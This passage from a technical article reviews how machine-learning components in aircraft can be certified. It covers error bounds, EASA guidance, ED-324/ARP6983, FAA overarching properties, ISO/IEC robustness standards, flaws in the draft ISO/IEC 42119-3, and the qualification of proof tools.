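N is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The model's complexity, d, is the largest number of examples that models of this type can label in every possible way. With N = 50,000, d = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 30 percentage points, so a model with a 2 percent error rate in training could have an error rate of up to 32 percent in service. Reducing the bound to 5 points would take about 3.5 million examples.

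EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and allows applicants to derive bounds from testing instead. For example, Hoeffding's inequality implies that with 10,000 independent test examples, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, whatever the size of the network. This bound holds only if they did not use the test set to choose the network and if conditions in service match those in the test set.

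### ED-324/ARP6983

Issue 2 of EASA's guidance refers applicants to industry standards for defining the parameters of the ODD, and EASA expects to refine its guidance on data requirements as those standards develop. The standard most likely to supply the missing details is ED-324/ARP6983, which covers how to develop and assure aircraft systems that use machine learning. It is a joint project of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart, SAE International.

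EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The earlier takeoff example comes from work on defining ODDs by Fateh Kaakai, one of the group's chairs, so the standard may treat ODDs in a similar way. The group plans to publish supporting information and use cases in June 2027 to help companies apply the standard. A separate report, due at the same time, will examine gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning.

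After the standard is published, regulators will still have to recognise it before it becomes an accepted route to approval. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this for DO-178C, the standard for ordinary aircraft software.

### The US overarching properties

EASA's guidance follows the steps of development. A US alternative, which the FAA developed with NASA and industry, concentrates on the finished product. The applicant argues that the product has three "overarching properties":

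- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the product does what its definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the bearing estimator, a proof of local stability would support correctness. Intent depends on whether the stated error limit meets the maintenance planners' needs, and partly on the training data, because nobody has written down the right answer for every reading.

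Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network. Engineers can search ordinary software for code that no requirement calls for, but they cannot single out an unnecessary part of a network, because almost every weight may affect every output. They can instead prove that certain unwanted behaviours never occur, for example that the estimate never rises when wear increases, but only for behaviours they have thought of in advance.

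The properties give applicants more freedom than a list of objectives, but less guidance on how much evidence is enough. They are not a regulation, so an applicant would have to agree with the FAA on how to use them.

### ISO/IEC 24029-2 on robustness

The standard that deals most directly with formal methods is ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, which describes how to use them to assess the robustness of neural networks. It distinguishes four properties:

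- Stability: the output stays the same, or within a limit, throughout a region of inputs.
- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when the inputs change.
- Relevance: how much each input contributes to the output.
- Reachability: which states a system can enter when the network controls it over several steps.

The ISO/IEC standard's contents list includes solvers and abstract interpretation among the applicable methods. The standard gives engineers a common vocabulary to state which property they checked and how. It does not specify by how many hours a bearing-life estimate may change. It covers trained networks, so following it provides little evidence about the training data.

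### The draft ISO/IEC 42119-3

A broader document, the draft technical specification 42119-3, covers the verification and validation of AI systems. Its July 2025 version lists "data quality assessment" among the objectives of formal methods but describes no formal method for assessing a dataset (ISO/IEC, 2025). It explains abstract interpretation, solvers and model checking (an automated search through a system's possible states), mainly as ways to check an existing model. It mentions that abstract interpretation can also be applied during training but gives no procedure.

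The draft comes closest to checking training data with FANNet, a method that uses model checking to find how much noise a trained network tolerates. According to the draft, the resulting counterexamples can reveal bias from training. If small disturbances often change "worn" to "healthy" but never the reverse, the training set may contain too few worn bearings, so the engineers should count them. But the same pattern could arise because worn bearings naturally give readings closer to the boundary between the classes. Finding no such pattern would not show that the labels are correct, either. The draft could have described methods that address data, such as limits on slope, static analysis for data leakage, or certificates of robustness to a stated number of faulty records.

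#### Soundness and completeness

The draft defines soundness twice. It first calls it the ability to "correctly identify all valid behaviours" of a system. Two sentences later, it gives the usual definition, that a sound method never reports a false property as proved.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose a tool checks 100 requirements, of which 80 are true, and reports that all 100 hold. If "valid behaviours" means the true requirements, the tool counts as sound because it identified all 80. Under the usual definition it is unsound, because it "proved" 20 false requirements. The conflict disappears if "valid" means "possible for this network", as the draft's example of over-approximation suggests. Engineers should therefore use the usual definition and quote it in their evidence.

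The draft also claims, incorrectly, that any method for verifying deep networks has to balance soundness against completeness. Branch and bound is both sound and complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, but it can take a long time to run. A tool can stay fast and sound by sometimes returning "unknown", which gives up only completeness.

According to the draft, solvers are typically complete but may be unsound "in specific cases", which it does not identify. Rounding errors can make a solver unsound. So can replacing a curved activation function with straight lines, which engineers do so that a linear solver can handle it. The proof is sound if the lines enclose the whole curve, though the solver may fail to prove some true properties. If the lines only run close to the curve, the solver may report a false property as proved.

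#### Smaller networks and undecided problems

The draft states that results proved on a smaller, abstract network are "assumed" to hold for the larger one. This omits the essential step of proving that the smaller network over-approximates the original in the direction needed for the requirement.

The draft's advice on undecided problems also needs care. If a solver can neither prove nor disprove a requirement, the draft recommends strengthening the condition on the inputs, the condition on the outputs, or both. Suppose the requirement is that the estimate changes by less than 20 hours when the readings change by up to 5 percent:

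- Limiting the readings to changes of 3 percent may let the solver finish, but the proof then leaves changes between 3 and 5 percent unchecked.
- Tightening the output limit to 15 hours is safe if the proof succeeds. But a counterexample with a change of 18 hours violates only the new requirement.

An applicant that follows this advice must therefore state which requirement the solver finally settled.

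The July 2025 draft went back to its committee that October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a revised draft, 42119-3.2, for formal approval on 6 February 2026. The revision's catalogue summary (ISO/IEC, 2026) matches the earlier one word for word, but it covers only the document's scope, so it doesn't show whether the committee corrected these passages. Applicants should check the revised clauses before citing them.

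### What the applicant must still argue

A successful proof leaves the applicant with three things to justify: the specification, the ODD and the proof tool.

The specification has to reflect what matters for safety. A change of 20 hours in estimated life is minor if the workshop replaces bearings with 200 hours left, but serious if it waits until 10 are left. A solver cannot determine how large a change is acceptable. EASA therefore asks applicants to validate their requirements and to pass any that arise during development to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

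EASA asks experts on the aircraft system and on the learned component to review the ODD's parameters, their ranges and the relations between them. If an airline switches to a different lubricant that makes bearings wear faster at the same load, speed and temperature, every reading may still lie within the ODD and every proof about the network still holds, but the network's estimates will be too high. EASA also wants the system to monitor its ODD in service, but a monitor cannot detect the new lubricant unless a sensor or maintenance record identifies it.

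#### Trusting the tools

Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but to accept a proof they have to trust the tool that produced it. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the 2026 verification contest.

For ordinary aircraft software, DO-178C requires a company to qualify any tool that replaces a required activity if nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, also requires the company to show that the method is sound and its assumptions hold. EASA similarly proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

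An applicant could meet such a requirement by qualifying the proof tool itself, though this may be difficult for academic software that changes every year. It could instead have the tool write out each proof for a smaller program to check, and qualify only that program. Or it could run another tool on the same problem, provided that the two do not share code or the same mistake in translating the requirement being checked.

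Tools that search for faulty data raise the same issue. If a surrogate flags 500 of 50,000 labels as doubtful and an expert reviews all 500, the review will catch the surrogate's false alarms but not the wrong labels it missed. An applicant that cites the search as evidence that the other 49,500 labels are correct is relying on output that nobody has verified. To support that claim, the applicant could check a random sample of the unflagged records or qualify the surrogate for this use. Road vehicles and industry may get more specific guidance, because a draft functional safety standard, ISO 22440, contains an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), an open-source project on safety-critical Linux.
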